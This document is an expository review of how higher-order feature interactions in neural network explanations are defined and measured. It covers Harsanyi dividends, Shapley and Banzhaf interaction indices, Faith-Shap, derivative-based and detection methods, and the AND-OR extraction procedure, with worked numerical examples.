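# Higher-order feature interactions in neural network explanations: how they are measured, why they arise and whether they transfer

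## What is a feature interaction, and what makes it higher-order?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, a photograph or a patient's record, into numbers, such as the probability that a review is favourable or that a certain word comes next. It computes them using millions or billions of learned weights, and nobody can tell why it produced a particular output by reading those weights. Researchers in explainable AI develop methods for finding the reasons. The most common methods return one score for each feature of the input, which may be a word, a region of an image or a column in a table. A feature interaction is the part of the output that several features produce jointly and that no smaller group of them accounts for. Researchers call an interaction higher-order when it involves many features.

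### What one score per feature leaves out

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys methods that explain a single prediction by dividing the credit for it among the features, so that each feature gets one score. A popular way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of how groups of players share what they earn together. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the output when that feature is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

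A list of this kind fully explains the output only if each feature changes it by the same amount whatever the other features are. Words in a sentence rarely work like that. Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, gave the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" to a language model trained to judge film reviews. Individually, "never" and "fails" both had strongly negative effects, but the pair had a strongly positive one. All the effects together summed to +0.98, a clearly favourable verdict. When the researchers masked "never", which removed every effect involving that word, the total fell to −0.96. A list that scores each word separately has no entry for the effect of the pair.

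Good models also handle negation better than bad ones. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) compares two sentiment classifiers on the sentence "this movie was not bad". A compact language model pretrained on a large body of text classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, while a convolutional network trained from scratch classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. In the pretrained model, "not" and "bad" had a positive joint effect, whereas most joint effects in the convolutional network were negative, including that of "movie" and "bad".

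Idioms are the other common example. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023) uses "green hand", meaning a beginner. *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses "raining cats and dogs", which means "heavy rain" only when all four words are present together.

The difficulty also arises outside language. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the function x1 + 2·x2·x3, evaluated where all three features equal 1, with each feature averaging zero. Every feature has a Shapley value of 1, because the joint term contributes 2 and the rule splits it evenly between x2 and x3. Yet a change in x2 or x3 moves the output twice as far as the same change in x1. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, checked how often features with similar scores play different roles in models trained on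 four real tabular datasets. Oh labelled each feature by how it acted, such as alone, amplified by the others or made redundant by them. Among pairs of features with nearly identical Shapley scores, 45–57% had different labels. That figure covers only the features with a relevant effect and a stable label, which were 812 of 3,360 cases.

### Masking, baseline values and the output to explain

To measure a joint effect, researchers have to run the network with some of the features missing. They first choose how to divide the input into input variables, units that they can keep or remove as a whole. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, picked out ten words or phrases of a prompt by hand, ten blocks of an image, or nine parts of a motorbike (seat, light, front wheel and so on) stored as a cloud of points in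 space. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, studied a network that evaluates positions in the board game Go. They used ten stones at a time as input variables and left the other stones on the board as a fixed background. Both papers come from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which has produced much of the research on interactions of this kind.

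Most networks cannot process an input with missing variables, so masking a variable means replacing it with a baseline value chosen to represent absence. Li and Zhang used the dataset average for columns of a table, zero for pixels of handwritten digits, and the centre of the cloud for three-dimensional points. For text, Zhang and colleagues replaced the network's internal vector for a word with a fixed "no information" vector. Go is easier because a stone can simply be removed from the board. Sarpong and Commey list other common baselines, including a blurred copy of the image and a random training example. None of these baselines is neutral, and changing the baseline can change the interactions.

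A masked state is a copy of the input in which each variable is either kept or masked, so n variables have 2^n masked states (eight for three variables and 1,024 for ten). The usual notation is x_T for the state that keeps the variables in the set T and masks all others, so x_∅ is the state in which every variable is masked.

The method also needs a single number to explain, written v(x), but most networks output many. For a classifier, researchers usually use the log odds of the correct class, v = log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to that class. Log odds are 0 at a probability of 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. For a language model, v is usually the log odds of the next token (a word or part of a word). For the Go network, it is the log odds that white wins.

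This choice alone can create or remove interactions. Suppose that the log odds start at 0 and that each of two words adds 2, so that both together give 4. The words do not interact on that scale. Converting the same outputs to probabilities, with no change to the network, gives 0.50 with neither word, 0.88 with either word alone and 0.98 with both. The second word now adds much less than the first, and the two words have a joint effect of 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28.

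### The AND interaction

In 1963 the economist John Harsanyi defined the dividend of a group of players as what the group earns beyond the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) carried the idea over to neural networks, with input variables as the players and the network's output as the payoff. For a set S of variables the Harsanyi dividend is

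I(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(x_T)

The sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself, and |S| is the number of variables in S. The sign is plus when T leaves out an even number of S's variables and minus when it leaves out an odd number. For a pair, the formula is the output with both variables, minus the output with each one alone, plus the output with neither. Kang and colleagues use the same formula under its mathematical name, the Möbius transform.

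Researchers call I(S) an AND interaction, because it contributes to the output only when every variable in S is unmasked. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) writes each interaction as a switch multiplied by a weight: the switch is 1 if all the words in S are present and 0 if any is masked, and the weight is I(S). (There are also OR interactions, for which one unmasked variable is enough.)

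The invented outputs below show the arithmetic for three variables, the words in the phrase "not very good". Here v is a sentiment classifier's log odds that the phrase is favourable.

| Words kept | Output v | Calculation of I for exactly these words | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| not | −0.5 | −0.5 − 0.5 | −1.0 |
| very | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 | 0 |
| good | 2.5 | 2.5 − 0.5 | 2.0 |
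| not, very | −0.5 | −0.5 − (−0.5) − 0.5 + 0.5 | 0 |
| not, good | −1.5 | −1.5 − (−0.5) − 2.5 + 0.5 | −3.0 |
| very, good | 3.5 | 3.5 − 0.5 − 2.5 + 0.5 | 1.0 |
| not, very, good | −2.0 | −2.0 − (−0.5) − (−1.5) − 3.5 + (−0.5) + 0.5 + 2.5 − 0.5 | −1.5 |

The largest effect, −3.0, comes from combining "not" with "good", and it more than cancels the positive effect of "good". "Very" has no effect alone but adds 1.0 when combined with "good". The three words together have a further effect of −1.5, because "very" raises the score of "good" but lowers the score of "not good", and no single word or pair accounts for that reversal.

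The output of a masked state is the sum of the interactions of all subsets of its unmasked words. With "not" masked, the remaining words are "very" and "good", and the sum is 0.5 + 0 + 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.5, which matches the table. All eight interactions add up to −2.0, the output for the whole phrase.

A word's Shapley value can be computed from the same table by dividing each interaction equally among the words in it and adding up that word's shares. "Not" gets −3.0 and "good" gets 0.5. "Very" gets exactly 0 (half of 1.0 minus a third of 1.5), although deleting it would change the output. Janizek and colleagues describe a clearer case, a network that computes "exclusive or", whose output is high when exactly one of two features is on. A standard method with one score per feature gave the same scores when both features were on as when both were off. Only the negative interaction between the features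 distinguished the two inputs.

The rebuilding works for any number of variables. In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) prove that the output on any masked state equals the sum of the interactions among the variables it keeps, plus the output with everything masked. The proof adds up I(S) for every subset S of the set of kept variables, U. The output v(x_T) of a smaller set T inside U appears in this sum once for each S that contains T and lies within U. Half of those appearances have a plus sign and half a minus sign, so they cancel, leaving only v(x_U), which appears once. The theorem has a separate term for the fully masked output because Ren and colleagues, by convention, first subtract that output from every other, which makes I(∅) zero. Chen and colleagues leave it in, so I(∅) = v(x_∅), as in the table. All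 other interactions are the same either way.

The counting argument uses no fact about neural networks, so eight random numbers in the column of outputs would decompose just as exactly. Li and Zhang raise this objection to earlier work from their own group, arguing that the interactions might be only a mathematical transformation of the output and correspond to nothing the network has learned. Because an exact reconstruction cannot rule this out, they examine whether a few interactions are enough to account for the output and whether the same ones recur elsewhere.

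### Order

The order of an interaction is the number of variables in it. In the table, "good" alone has order one, "not" with "good" has order two, and the whole phrase has order three. In the everyday sense, an interaction needs at least two variables. There is no agreed threshold for calling an interaction high-order. Zhou and colleagues, working with ten stones, use the term for interactions of six or more. Ten variables form 45 pairs and 386 groups of six or more.

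An interaction's order is separate from its size. The third-order effect in the table is larger than the effect of "very" with "good". But higher-order interactions are harder to understand and easier to break. A person can recognise a pair of words as a phrase and check it against other sentences. An AND interaction among eight stones vanishes if any one of them is missing. Ren and colleagues imagine an interaction among 100 variables and argue that such a fragile pattern is usually overfitting, a fit to accidents of the training data. Their argument rests on plausibility, and they allow for exceptions.

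### Interactions in the data, in the model and in one explanation

If smoking raises medical costs more for obese people than for others, then smoking and weight interact in the data, whether or not anyone trains a model. (Some papers use "interaction in the data" to mere correlation between features, but two features can be correlated and still affect the outcome separately.) A model trained on such data may pick up the interaction, miss it, or contain others that the data do not support. Oh tested this with an invented function in which no features interact. Oh's method gave every pair of features a score of zero when applied to the function itself. It gave some pairs scores of up to about 0.07 standard deviations of the output when applied to a random forest, a common model built from many decision trees, that had learned the function from noisy examples. Part of that may be error in the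 method, but the forest's approximations also contribute.

An interaction in the explanation of one input depends on that input, on the baseline values and on the choice of v. For x1 + 2·x2·x3 with a baseline of zero, the interaction of x2 and x3 is 2 at the input (1, 1, 1), but 0 at (1, 1, 0), because x3 already equals its baseline value and masking it changes nothing. A list of interactions from one input can therefore omit interactions that the model contains.

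Zhou and colleagues found that most of the interactions they extracted from KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, were high-order. They attributed this to training boards that nearly always hold similar numbers of black and white stones. Can skewed training data produce so many high-order interactions, in Go or in other domains? Does an interaction found in one input reappear in other inputs, in other networks and on unseen data, and does that depend on its order?

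## How do the main measures of interaction differ?

The Harsanyi dividend measures the joint effect of a set of variables while all other variables are masked. It assigns a number to every set, so ten variables produce 1,024 numbers. Most people who explain a prediction want a shorter list, usually of single variables and pairs, and many also want to know how a pair behaves when the rest of the input is present. The game-theoretic measures differ mainly in how they distribute the effects of the larger sets that a shorter list omits. Other methods find interactions from derivatives, a network's weights or a few masked states, and some of them define "interaction" differently.

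### Sharing out the effects of larger sets

Take a set S of variables and leave some of the other variables, the context T, unmasked. The joint effect of S in that context is

Δ_S(T) = Σ_{L ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v(x_{L ∪ T})

Δ_S(T) is the formula for the Harsanyi dividend with the context T left unmasked in every term, so it equals I(S) when T is empty. In general, it equals the sum of I(S ∪ R) over every subset R of T, so a larger context adds the dividends of larger sets. An index that averages Δ_S over contexts therefore assigns S its own dividend plus a fraction of the dividend of each larger set that contains S.

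The Shapley interaction index gives every context size the same weight. If S has s variables and a larger set containing it has t, S receives 1/(t − s + 1) of the larger set's dividend. For a single variable, the index is the ordinary Shapley value. The Banzhaf interaction index gives every individual context the same weight, so S receives (1/2)^(t − s) of the dividend, a share that halves with each extra variable. Neither index adds up to the network's output, because both count the same dividend several times. For example, a triple's dividend counts in full toward the triple and in part toward each pair inside it.

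Three newer indices limit the size of the feature sets they report and avoid the double counting. Each index's values sum to the model's output for the whole input minus its output with every feature masked, a property called efficiency.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, let each set no larger than the cap keep its own dividend, and divide each larger set's dividend equally among its subsets of exactly the capped size. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, define n-Shapley values, where n is the cap. Sets of size n get their Shapley interaction index, and smaller sets get a correction for the resulting double counting. With a cap of two, a variable's own entry is its Shapley value minus half the Shapley interaction index of every pair it belongs to.

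Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, treat the problem as curve fitting. They look for effects E of the allowed sets whose sums come closest to the network's output on all masked states, by minimising

Σ_S μ(S) · (v(x_S) − Σ_{T ⊆ S, |T| ≤ cap} E(T))²

The fit must be exact for the whole input and for the fully masked input. For every other set S, the weight μ(S) is proportional to 1 / (C(n, s) · s · (n − s)), where s is the size of S and C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size among n variables. Tsai and colleagues prove that this is the only weighting that satisfies efficiency, treats interchangeable variables alike, gives irrelevant variables no effect and makes the index of a sum of functions equal the sum of their indices. They also define a Faith-Banzhaf index, which weights all masked states equally and does not satisfy efficiency.

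The simplest test is the product v = x1·x2·x3, with all three variables equal to 1 and baseline values of 0. The output is 1 if all three are unmasked and 0 in the other seven states, so the triple has a dividend of 1 and every pair and single variable has a dividend of 0. The table shows the value of each index for this product, and its middle columns give the general rule for a set of t variables (t ≥ 3).

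| Index | Share of the larger set's dividend for each pair in it | Share for each single variable in it | Each pair in x1·x2·x3 | Each single variable in x1·x2·x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi dividend | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/(t − 1) | 1/t | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 1/2^(t − 2) | 1/2^(t − 1) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Shapley-Taylor, cap 2 | 2/(t(t − 1)) | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
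| n-Shapley values, n = 2 | 1/(t − 1) | 1/t − 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/6 |
| Faith-Shap, cap 2 | 6/(t(t + 1)) | −2(t − 2)/(t(t + 1)) | 1/2 | −1/6 |

An index capped at pairs can report pairwise effects when the function has only a three-way interaction. Three pairwise scores of 1/3 could come from x1·x2·x3 or from a sum of three pairwise products, each with a weight of 1/3. The cap also produces the negative scores for single variables, since no variable in x1·x2·x3 ever lowers the output. In Faith-Shap, these scores come from the fitting. The fitted effects add up to 0 with no variables present, −1/6 with one, 1/6 with two and 1 with three, so the error is 1/6 for each of the six subsets of one or two variables. Shapley-Taylor is exact for single variables but off by 1/3 for each pair, so its total squared error is twice that of Faith-Shap. The n-Shapley values match Faith-Shap here only because the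 largest set has three variables. For a product of four variables, they give each pair 1/3 and each single variable −1/4, while Faith-Shap gives 3/10 and −1/5.

Bordt and von Luxburg prove that n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all return the same values, the Harsanyi dividends, when the function contains no interaction larger than the cap. The theorem assumes that masked features take values drawn independently of the features that remain. The choice of index therefore matters only to the extent that the network has interactions above the cap, and someone who computes only pairs does not know whether it does.

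A cap can also hide pairs that exist. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a majority vote among three variables, where the output is 1 if at least two are present. Each pair has a dividend of 1, and the triple has a dividend of −2 because the third vote adds nothing. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair 1 − 2/2 = 0. Faith-Shap capped at two also gives each pair 0 and gives each single variable 1/3, which treats the votes as additive. With the same cap, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3 and each single variable 0, which attributes the whole output to pairs.

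Dhamdhere and colleagues consider the zero scores for pairs a failure because a majority is "all about interaction". They also object that the Shapley interaction index inflates the total. When a product of n variables has an output of 1, its pairwise scores sum to n/2. Subtracting these scores from the Shapley values to obtain main effects can give a main effect the wrong sign. In their example, x1 + x2 + x3 + c·x1·x2·x3, each main effect should be 1. By their definition, the subtraction gives 1 − c/6 (the paper prints 1 − c/3), which is negative when c exceeds 6.

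Tsai and colleagues make the opposite complaint about Shapley-Taylor. Below the cap, it measures a variable only with everything else masked, so its scores for single variables ignore how those variables act in realistic inputs. Both complaints are fair and reflect different aims. Shapley-Taylor keeps low-order effects separate from higher-order ones, while Faith-Shap gives the best approximation of the network's behaviour using only interactions up to the cap. Neither is well suited to finding out whether a network has high-order interactions, which requires the uncapped dividends.

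Without a shortcut, all of these indices require the model's output on every masked state. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, note that exact calculation is generally feasible only for models whose structure the algorithm can exploit, such as decision trees. Sampling reduces the number of model runs needed. For film reviews of 15 words, Tsai and colleagues needed about 890 runs to estimate Faith-Shap's pairwise scores well, compared with 32,768 for the exact values.

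Sampling error also makes high-order interactions harder to measure. If "masked" means an average over values drawn from the data, every output in the formula has some sampling error, and a seven-way effect combines 128 outputs. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on checkerboard functions, which consist of a single interaction of known order. With up to a million samples, they could estimate a three-way interaction precisely but could only detect that a seven-way one was present. Using too few samples also produced spurious lower-order effects.

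### The same pair in different contexts

Averaging over contexts can conceal the sign of an interaction as well as its size. Tsai and colleagues imagine eleven people working on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1 unit, and each pair present reduces the output by 0.1 units through poor cooperation. The joint effect of two people depends on who else is there. With nobody else, it is +1.9, because neither can do anything alone. With one colleague, it is −1.1, because either newcomer would have been enough to get the work started. With two or more colleagues, it is −0.1, the loss from poor cooperation. The indices weight these cases differently and disagree even on the sign.

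| Index | Weight on the empty context | Reported effect of each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor, cap 2 | 18% | +0.10 |
| Shapley interaction index | 10% | 0.00 |
| Faith-Shap, cap 2 | 4.5% | −0.09 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 0.2% | −0.11 |

One remedy is to report each context size separately. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Note*, define the pairwise interaction at context size m as

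I^(m)(i, j) = the average of Δ_{i,j}(T) over all contexts T that contain exactly m variables

The order m runs from 0 to n − 2, and the average of I^(m) over these values is the Shapley interaction index of the pair. They illustrate this with a face, where i and j are the eyes and the context is the rest of the face. In the eleven-worker example, I^(0) is 1.9, I^(1) is −1.1 and I^(2) to I^(9) are all −0.1.

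These papers call m the "order" of the interaction, which is easily misread as the number of variables that interact. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021) and *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) both use "order" to mean context size when studying which context sizes networks learn poorly. Suppose a function of ten variables consists only of the product x1·x2. With both variables equal to 1 and baseline values of 0, I^(m)(1, 2) is 1 at every context size. In these papers' terms, the function has an "eighth-order" interaction of full strength, even though its only interaction involves two variables. For the three-variable function x1·x2·x3, with all variables equal to 1 and the same baselines, I^(0)(1, 2) is 0 and I^(1)(1, 2) is 1.

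A large I^(m) at a large m may thus come from a true high-order interaction or from a pairwise interaction that is present in every context. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that I^(m) mixes the two. They propose a purified version, J^(m), which averages the Harsanyi dividends of the sets containing i, j and exactly m other variables. For the ten-variable function, J^(0)(1, 2) is 1 and all the others are 0.

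### Interactions from derivatives

Derivatives can measure interactions without masking variables one set at a time. If x1 and x2 interact, changing x2 changes how steeply the output rises with x1. The second derivative of the output with respect to both variables measures this change.

The raw second derivative at the input has a weakness, however. A confident network is often saturated: its output has flattened out, so small changes have no effect, and every derivative is close to zero. Janizek and colleagues avoid this in a method called Integrated Hessians. It builds on Integrated Gradients, which moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x and adds up each feature's slope along the way. The resulting score for feature i is itself a smooth function of the input, so they apply the procedure again to find how much feature j contributed to that score. For two different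 features the result is

Γ_ij = (x_i − x′_i)(x_j − x′_j) · ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) / ∂x_i ∂x_j dα dβ

The entries for all i and j, including i = j, sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. Janizek and colleagues interpret Γ_ii as the main effect of feature i. For x1·x2·x3 with a baseline of zero, each of the nine entries is 1/9 of the total, so a third of the total appears as main effects even though no variable has an effect on its own. The same happens with x1·x2, where each of the four entries is 1/4 of the total. The split between main effects and interactions therefore does not match the Harsanyi dividends.

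The method also has difficulty with networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input and pass positive inputs through unchanged. These networks consist of flat pieces, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth approximation, without retraining the network. Their method handles only pairs, but it scales well to many features because graphics processors compute second derivatives efficiently. It was slower than competing methods on small inputs, but with 500 features and 1,000 inputs, even a rough sampling estimate of the Shapley interaction index would have taken about 1,000 hours.

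Lerman, Venuto and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning*, extend the idea beyond pairs by defining the interaction of ℓ variables as the derivative of the output with respect to all ℓ of them. For x1·x2·x3, this gives 1 for the triple and, at the input (1, 1, 1), also 1 for each pair, because each pair's derivative is the remaining variable. To keep the search manageable, they extend only the strongest interactions of each order to the next, and average the results over a few representative inputs. A related method for images, Taylor-CAM, measures how much changing one region would change the importance of another. For example, a passing vehicle changes what a yield sign requires of a self-driving car.

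Lerman and colleagues identify three limits of Taylor-CAM. High-order derivatives take a lot of computation, a derivative describes only small changes around the current input, and the method can miss a relation when changing one of the objects involved leaves the answer the same. Suppose a network has to name the colour of the circle furthest from a pink square, and the two furthest circles are both blue. Turning the furthest one into a square would not change the answer, so Taylor-CAM may miss the relation between that circle and the pink square.

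### Detection from weights or from a few masked states

Some methods only detect which variables interact, leaving the size of the effect to be measured later. They generally use a statistical definition, under which variables interact if the function cannot be written as a sum of parts that each leave out at least one of them. By this definition, x1 and x2 interact in x1·x2·x3 because their effects are not additive when x3 is present, even though their Harsanyi dividend is zero. Every subset of an interacting set also interacts, which makes the search much easier. This property does not hold for Harsanyi dividends.

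Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, introduced Neural Interaction Detection, which needs no masked states. Features can interact only where a nonlinear unit combines them, so the method examines each unit in the first hidden layer. A set of features is a strong candidate if all of them have large weights into the same unit and that unit has strong paths to the output. Tsang (2020), in *Interpretable machine learning models via feature interaction discovery*, compared the method with an established statistical method, Additive Groves. Neural Interaction Detection recovered nearly as many of the true higher-order interactions and ran orders of magnitude faster. However, it ranks interactions for the whole network and does not explain individual predictions. Janizek and colleagues add that it works only on plain feedforward networks,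 which excludes convolutional networks and language models built on attention.

Archipelago, which Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) introduced in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?*, works on any model and explains single predictions. It computes the joint effect of each pair of features in two contexts, with all other features at their actual values and with all of them at their baseline values, and averages the squares of the two results. The number of model runs therefore grows with the square of the number of features instead of doubling with each new feature. Archipelago then merges overlapping pairs into larger sets and scores each set by how much the output changes when only its features move from their baseline to their actual values.

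Archipelago handles x1·x2·x3 correctly. Each pair has a joint effect of 1 when the third variable is present and 0 when it is absent, the three pairs merge, and the triple gets a score of 1. But Archipelago also merges the two pairs in x1·x2 + x2·x3 into one set of three because they share x2, even though this function has no three-way interaction. A large set from Archipelago is therefore weak evidence of a high-order interaction.

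The two contexts suffice only if mixtures of actual and baseline values create no high-order interactions of their own, an assumption that Tsang and colleagues state. They tested Archipelago's detector on four artificial functions of 40 variables. Three of these contained conditions that held only if as many as 20 variables had particular values. Archipelago ranked the interacting pairs perfectly on all four functions. On the three with such conditions, the Shapley interaction index and Neural Interaction Detection scored between 0.50 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance, and Shapley-Taylor scored at most 0.78. The result shows how easily random contexts miss a condition on 20 variables, but the test favoured Archipelago because the conditions suited its two contexts.

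### A measure for the whole dataset

Friedman's H-statistic is the usual global measure for tabular data. Friedman and Popescu (2008) based it on partial dependence in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. Partial dependence is the model's average output when one or two features are held at chosen values and the others vary as they do in the data. For a pair of features, the H-statistic gives the share of variation in their joint partial dependence that the sum of their individual partial dependences does not explain.

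Averaging over the data can erase an interaction that is strong in every prediction. If three independent features each average zero, the partial dependence of x1·x2·x3 on any two of them is flat, so only a three-feature version of the H-statistic can detect the interaction. The H-statistic is also a share, so it can be large when its denominator is tiny. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) describes a model of many small decision trees fitted to artificial data with a known interaction between x1 and x2. The H-statistic ranked the pairs x8 and x9, and x7 and x10, above that interaction, although none of those four features was used to generate the outcome.

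### What a negative interaction means

A correct interaction score can still be hard to interpret. Tsang and colleagues use the example of "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie". Shapley-Taylor and Integrated Hessians give pairs such as "bad" and "awful" a positive interaction, because the second word lowers the predicted sentiment less than it would alone. A reader who sees a positive score for two negative words may conclude that the model has failed. Archipelago avoids this problem by detecting interactions separately from scoring them, so its score shows that the two words together lower the predicted sentiment.

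Negative scores are ambiguous in another way, which Oh examined in 2026. The same score can arise when two features substitute for each other or when one cancels the effect of the other. Two functions of two switches show this, if a masked switch is equally likely to be on or off. The first function gives 1 if at least one switch is on. When both are on in the input, they substitute for each other, and their interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25. The second function gives 1 only if both switches are on. When the first is on and the second is off in the input, the second cancels the effect of the first, and the interaction is 0 − 0 − 0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25.

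Oh separates the two cases by also measuring what the other features do without the first one. In the either-switch function, the second switch alone raises the output to 0.25 above its average, so it can replace the first. In the both-switches function, it lowers the output to 0.25 below its average. Oh uses this comparison to choose between two of six labels, redundant and gated (switched off by the others). The other four labels are inactive, standalone, amplified and reversed.

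In tests with known answers, interaction values alone never distinguished substitution from gating, while Oh's labels identified both with about 75% accuracy. The labels do not require a new index, and they did slightly better overall when applied to ordinary Shapley interaction values and the scores of the remaining features (0.88–0.91) than when applied to Oh's own estimates (0.86–0.88). Oh's method was also slightly worse than the dedicated indices at finding which pairs interact.

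Sarpong and Commey argue in their 2026 survey that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they ask researchers to report their own. Their checklist covers methods that give one score per feature. For interaction scores, it should also include the cap and the weighting of contexts. Interaction effects can also vary with the input. In Oh's model of medical insurance costs, smoking has a large effect of its own, and the part due to its interaction with other features changes sign at a body-mass index of 30.

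## How are AND and OR interactions extracted from a network, and why are only a few large?

The 1,024 Harsanyi dividends of ten input variables make a readable explanation only if they are sparse, meaning that most are close to zero. Whether they are sparse depends partly on the kind of rule the network follows. For example, an image classifier might add 1 to its score for "sky" whenever at least one of ten blue patches is visible. Every set with an odd number of patches then has a dividend of +1 and every set with an even number has −1, so this simple rule makes every dividend nonzero except the one for the fully masked input. Ren and colleagues use a sky detector of this kind as an example of dividends that are not sparse. Quanshi Zhang's group therefore uses a second kind of interaction alongside the AND interaction.

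### The OR interaction

An OR interaction contributes to the output when at least one variable in its set is unmasked. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with the review "This movie is boring and disappointing", where either adjective alone makes the review negative. The formula is

I_or(S) = −Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(x_{N∖T})

Here N is the set of all input variables and N∖T is that set without T, so each term is the output with only the variables in T masked. Suppose the log odds of a negative review are 3 if at least one of the adjectives is present and 0 if neither is. For the pair, the formula gives −3 + 3 + 3 − 0 = 3. For each adjective alone, it gives 3 − 3 = 0. A single OR interaction therefore describes the whole rule, while describing it with Harsanyi dividends takes three: 3 for each adjective and −3 for the pair.

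An OR interaction is an AND interaction with "present" and "absent" exchanged. In the example, the effect disappears only when both adjectives are masked, which is an AND condition on absences. If we start from the full review and treat masking a word as adding it, the Harsanyi dividend of the pair is 0 − 3 − 3 + 3 = −3, the loss from masking both words. Reversing the sign gives the OR interaction.

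The same exchange gives a reconstruction theorem for OR interactions. The output on any masked state equals the fully masked output plus the sum of all OR interactions that include at least one unmasked variable. Since AND interactions alone or OR interactions alone can reproduce every output, a method that uses both needs a rule for dividing the output between them.

### The extraction procedure

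Researchers first choose about ten input variables. For images, Zhang and colleagues divide the output of an early layer into 25 blocks and take the ten with the largest average activation. The other 15 blocks stay unmasked throughout, as do the unselected words of a prompt. The interactions therefore describe how the chosen variables combine while the rest of the input stays fixed, and Chen and colleagues claim faithfulness only for those variables.

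The network then runs on all 2^n masked states. The number of variables, n, stays small because 20 variables would require more than a million runs. Chen and colleagues needed about 45 seconds per sentence to extract interactions from two versions of BERT, an early pretrained language model.

Next, the method divides each output into a part for AND interactions to explain and a part for OR interactions to explain:

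v_and(x_T) = 0.5 · v(x_T) + γ_T

v_or(x_T) = 0.5 · v(x_T) − γ_T

Each masked state has one adjustable number, γ_T, and the two parts, v_and and v_or, add up to v(x_T) whatever its value. Applying the Harsanyi formula to v_and gives the AND interactions, and applying the OR formula to v_or gives the OR interactions. Mingjie Li and Quanshi Zhang proposed this split in 2023.

The fourth step chooses the values of γ. The method looks for the values that minimise the total size of all the effects:

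Σ_{S ⊆ N} ( |I_and(S)| + |I_or(S)| )

The LASSO, a regression technique that tends to set unneeded coefficients to exactly zero, uses the same penalty. Chen and colleagues compute the interactions from an initial γ, adjust γ by gradient descent to reduce the total, and repeat until the total stops falling. They justify the criterion by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation.

The extraction must also tolerate small errors, because matching the outputs exactly would require extra interactions for every slight irregularity. Errors in the outputs affect high-order interactions most. An AND interaction of k variables adds and subtracts 2^k outputs, so if each output has an independent error with variance σ², the interaction's error has variance 2^k · σ². At order ten, the standard deviation of this error is 32 times that of a single output's error. Ren and colleagues and Chen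 and colleagues therefore let the method learn a small correction to each output. Ren and colleagues limit it to 4% of the difference between the outputs for the full and fully masked inputs, and Chen and colleagues limit it to 2%. Two papers from 2025, *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* and *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, keep both the loss and the correction.

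In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues used a more direct version without γ. It adjusts the effects themselves to minimise the same total, while keeping their sum within ε of the network's output on every masked state. They set ε to 2% of the difference between the network's outputs on the unmasked and fully masked input, averaged over inputs.

The last step keeps only the salient interactions, those whose absolute effect exceeds a threshold. Zhang et al. used ε as the threshold, while Ren et al. and Chen et al. mostly used 5% of the largest effect in the same input, so the papers' counts of salient interactions are not directly comparable.

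The result is the AND-OR logical model. It predicts the output on a masked state by adding a constant, the AND effects whose variables are all unmasked, and the OR effects with at least one unmasked variable. Chen and colleagues prove that with all the effects included and no tolerance, this sum is exact on every masked state for every γ. The group calls this property universal matching. Because it holds for every γ, it gives no reason to prefer one split to another.

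### How many interactions are salient

Zhang and colleagues applied the procedure to image classifiers, language models and a classifier of three-dimensional point clouds. The image classifiers were VGG-16 and three sizes of ResNet, tested on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per category. The language models were Qwen2.5, Phi-4 and smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 model, with up to 14 billion parameters. These models predicted the next token in 100 sentences on subjects such as monetary policy and public health. The point-cloud classifier was PointNet, tested on 100 motorbikes.

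There are 2,048 possible effects with ten variables, counting AND and OR separately, and 1,024 with the nine parts of a motorbike. The average number of salient interactions per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models and did not vary much with model size.

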